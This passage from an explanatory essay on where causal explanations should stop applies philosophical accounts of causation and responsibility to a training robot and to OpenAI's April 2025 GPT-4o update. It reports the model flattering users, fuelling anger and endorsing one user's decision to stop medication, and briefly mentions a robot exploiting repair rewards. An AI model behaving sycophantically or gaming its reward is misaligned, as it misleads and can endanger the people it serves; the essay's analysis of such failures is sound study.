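This rule fits Collingwood's car better than it fits a forest fire. We readily cite lightning as the cause of a fire, although Woodward notes that lightning is hard to intervene on. A remedy may also have little to do with the cause. Aspirin cures headaches, but we don't explain a headache by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, an engineer could fix the robot by adding an instruction to take the shortcut at J, but "nobody had added that instruction" would be a poor explanation of the detour.

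### How much detail a cause should have

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red, rather than that it was scarlet or coloured, because she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but would have ignored a green one. Similarly, any reward below 1.5 on trip 5 would have sent the robot on the detour, so "the trip went badly" is more proportional than "it fell and scored −20".

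Woodward also values *robust* causes, which produce the same effect in many different circumstances. A weakened immune system may not kill someone by itself, but it can in combination with any of many infections. By this standard, we should trace the detour back past the fall and stop at the slippery floor, which would probably have led to the detour even without that particular fall.

Suppose two robots train on the same slippery floor and only one of them falls. The floor can't explain why the one that fell takes the detour and the other doesn't, so we have to cite the fall even though it is the less robust cause. Woodward treats robustness as something we value in a cause, not as a test of whether something is a cause. Robustness can help us choose between two good answers, but we still need the foil to determine which answers are good.

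### Where dependence fails and where the records end

We might also stop where the action no longer depends on what came before. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's water. An assassin sees this and poisons his wine, and the man dies. If the antidote had been in the wine, she would have poisoned the water. The death therefore doesn't depend on which drink the bodyguard chose, but Halpern's modified definition still counts that choice as a cause, because it lets us hold the poison in the wine fixed while we imagine moving the antidote there.

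The penalty for falling is similar. The size of the shortcut's entry depends on the penalty, and the detour depends on that entry, but the detour doesn't depend on the penalty. Dependence can hold at each step of a chain without holding from one end to the other, which is why some philosophers reject Lewis's view that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first always causes the third.

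If we stopped at every such gap, we would lose some real causes. When the robot made ten more trips after its fall, it would probably have ended up on the detour even without the fall, but the fall still put it there. A gap in one branch also doesn't end the others. The detour doesn't depend on the penalty, but it does depend on the slippery floor, because a non-slip mat would have made trip 5 a success. We can use dependence to decide which branches to follow, but not how far to follow them.

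Many investigations end only because the records run out. If the robot's log records a fall but contains nothing about the floor, an engineer with only the log has to stop at the fall. This limits what we can know, but it doesn't change what the causes were. If someone deleted the log, we would have to stop at the table, but the fall would still have caused the detour. Stopping where the records end also gives a lot of power to whoever keeps them. An honest explanation should therefore make clear whether it stops because the question has been answered or because there is no more evidence.

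### From an action to another agent's request

Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, specifies how to take each step back. The definition builds on Khan's earlier work with Yves Lespérance and treats history as a sequence of actions. The direct cause of an effect is the action that made it true, as long as no later action made it false again. Earlier actions are causes too if they made the direct cause possible or allowed it to have its effect. An action then explains an outcome if it meets either of these conditions:

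- It is a cause of the outcome.
- It caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome.

The definition is recursive because its second condition uses the word "explains". We can apply it repeatedly to trace an action back to an intention, then to another agent's earlier action, and then to that agent's intention.

In Khan's example, a drone intends to pass through point A on the way to its destination. After takeoff, a controller warns it of a storm at A and asks it to visit point B, so it flies there instead. The flight to B explains why the drone visited B, but Khan calls this explanation obvious and hardly useful. The drone flew there because it intended to visit B, and it intended to because of the controller's request, so the request also explains the visit. If we knew why the controller made the request, perhaps because of a commitment to safety, we could trace the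 explanation back another step.

The recursion stops at any intention that an agent already had when the recorded history began, so where it stops depends on when someone started the record. The definition also doesn't rank the explanations that satisfy it, so we still have to choose between the flight and the request. Khan assumes that a separate system can recognise intentions, but doesn't say how.

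The robot with only a table has no intentions for such a system to recognise, so the recursion would never reach the fall. We would need to add a step from an action to the training events that changed the policy, and another from those events to the people who arranged them. People have intentions, so Khan's definition would apply from there. For instance, we might discover that the robot trained on a slippery floor because a manager had asked for it to be ready by Friday.

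### Responsibility when later acts depend on earlier ones

Once the chain reaches people, we may want to know how responsible each of them was. This is harder to work out when they respond to each other, or when one person's later actions depend on their own earlier ones.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a glass of water and always uses the second if the water isn't already poisoned. She poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. To prevent the death, we would have to change both choices, so the but-for test identifies the cause as her poisoning the water the first time together with her not poisoning it the second time. This is strange, because she held back the second time only because the water was already poisoned.

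Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that choice in the imagined alternative. If the first poisoning hadn't happened, the assassin would have found clean water at her second chance, so her second choice can't be part of the cause. It becomes a *contingency*, something we may change in the test without counting it as a cause. Their definition also excludes the bodyguard's choice, because changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim.

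Hana Chockler and Halpern had proposed measuring an agent's responsibility as m/k, where k is the total number of actions in a cause and its contingency, and m is the number of actions in the cause that are the agent's. The assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, because preventing the death means changing two actions, while an assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. Being ready to try again therefore reduces her responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k, so both assassins get 1. Under their definition, a company that released a faulty model couldn't reduce its responsibility by showing that it would have released the model a week later anyway.

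They tested their changes on simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for cases like the bodyguard and the assassin changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in a game and still disagree widely about who was responsible for the result.

### Why GPT-4o flattered its users

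In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former US government technologists wrote, it endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. We can trace such a reply back using OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

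1. The model gave a reply that was too agreeable.
2. The updated policy made such replies more likely.
3. The update combined several changes to training, one of which was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.
4. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
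5. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testing and release didn't make the policy sycophantic. They explain why people received replies from a model that OpenAI could have held back.

The reply also had a possible cause in the state. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour. Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, which altered the state. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which altered the policy. The new prompt may have helped even if the old one was not the main cause, so we could not infer from its success where the explanation should stop.

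Several of the stopping rules don't clearly identify a stopping point here. The ratings signal was new and therefore unusual, but so were the changes involving memory and more recent data. The most robust cause may be the practice of rewarding what people approve of. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Georgetown Law describes sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that existed well before April. But this practice can't explain why the model became more sycophantic after that update. OpenAI released the update voluntarily, but we don't know whether it was fully informed when it did.

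We also don't know how much the sycophancy depended on each change. OpenAI says that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the effect. Neither of its reports describes retraining the model without the ratings signal to test this. Thumbs-up ratings are a plausible part of the explanation, but this evidence doesn't establish that they caused the flattery.

Different people could reasonably stop at different points:

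| Person | What they want to know | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|
| User | Does this praise mean that my plan is good? | The policy, which had become too ready to agree |
| Engineer | What should we change before the next update? | The reward signals, their relative weights and the missing test |
| Regulator | Who could have prevented this, and what did they know? | The release decision and the evidence behind it |

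A user can stop relying on the model's praise without knowing about the reward signals. An engineer whose explanation stopped at the policy could restore the old model but might repeat the mistake in the next update. A regulator has to go beyond the technical causes. Georgetown Law asks who authorised the release, what OpenAI already knew about the risk, and how well a model has to do on internal tests before release.

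Georgetown Law also goes further back, to the shrinking of OpenAI's safety workforce in the year before the update. That could be important, but the brief gives no evidence that a larger team would have added a test for sycophancy or stopped the release. A regulator would need that evidence before treating the loss of staff as a cause of this incident.

### The case for stopping at the reward function

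Someone might argue that every explanation of a trained agent's behaviour should end at the reward function. Designers can inspect and change it, and it affects all of training, not just one trip. OpenAI says that the set of reward signals and their weights "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". The reward function was a good place to stop for the robot that Nashed and colleagues studied, which planned to collect repair rewards indefinitely.

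The delivery robot shows why this doesn't always work. Its reward function is the same whether or not it falls on trip 5, but it takes the detour if it fell and the shortcut if it didn't. To explain that difference, we need to know what happened during training.

For GPT-4o, an explanation that stopped at the reward function would also omit the source of some rewards. The ratings signal rewarded agreeable replies only to the extent that users rated them better. An engineer would have to examine those ratings and the formula that turned them into rewards. The model's behaviour before the update could matter too, since it affects which replies the model produces for training to reward.

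Repeated training could help us decide whether the reward function is the right place to stop. If agents with different random seeds and starting policies all develop the same behaviour under one reward function but not under another, the reward function is a robust cause. If the behaviour appears in only some of the runs, we should look at what happened in those runs.

### Training and blame

Saying "the model learned it in training" can make it sound as if nobody was responsible. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model "skewed towards" insincere support as a result. Quoting only the part about the model would leave out a decision that people made. In its longer account, OpenAI accepts that interpreting user feedback correctly is ultimately its responsibility.

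Tracing behaviour to training can also make it too easy to blame people. Some users probably gave a thumbs-up to agreeable replies, and their ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy. But suppose preventing it would have required changing at least 1,000 ratings. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of those ratings has a responsibility of only 1/1,000. Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the person believed at the time. Someone who liked a friendly answer had no reason to think they were helping to train a model that would tell another user to trust a dangerous idea.

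The engineers who added the ratings signal knew more about its purpose, but each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. To blame them, we would need to know whether they could have foreseen the combined effect. The people who approved the release made the model available to users. They had the test results and the expert testers' doubts, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But neither OpenAI's reports nor the Georgetown brief establishes what each of these people knew when they approved the release.
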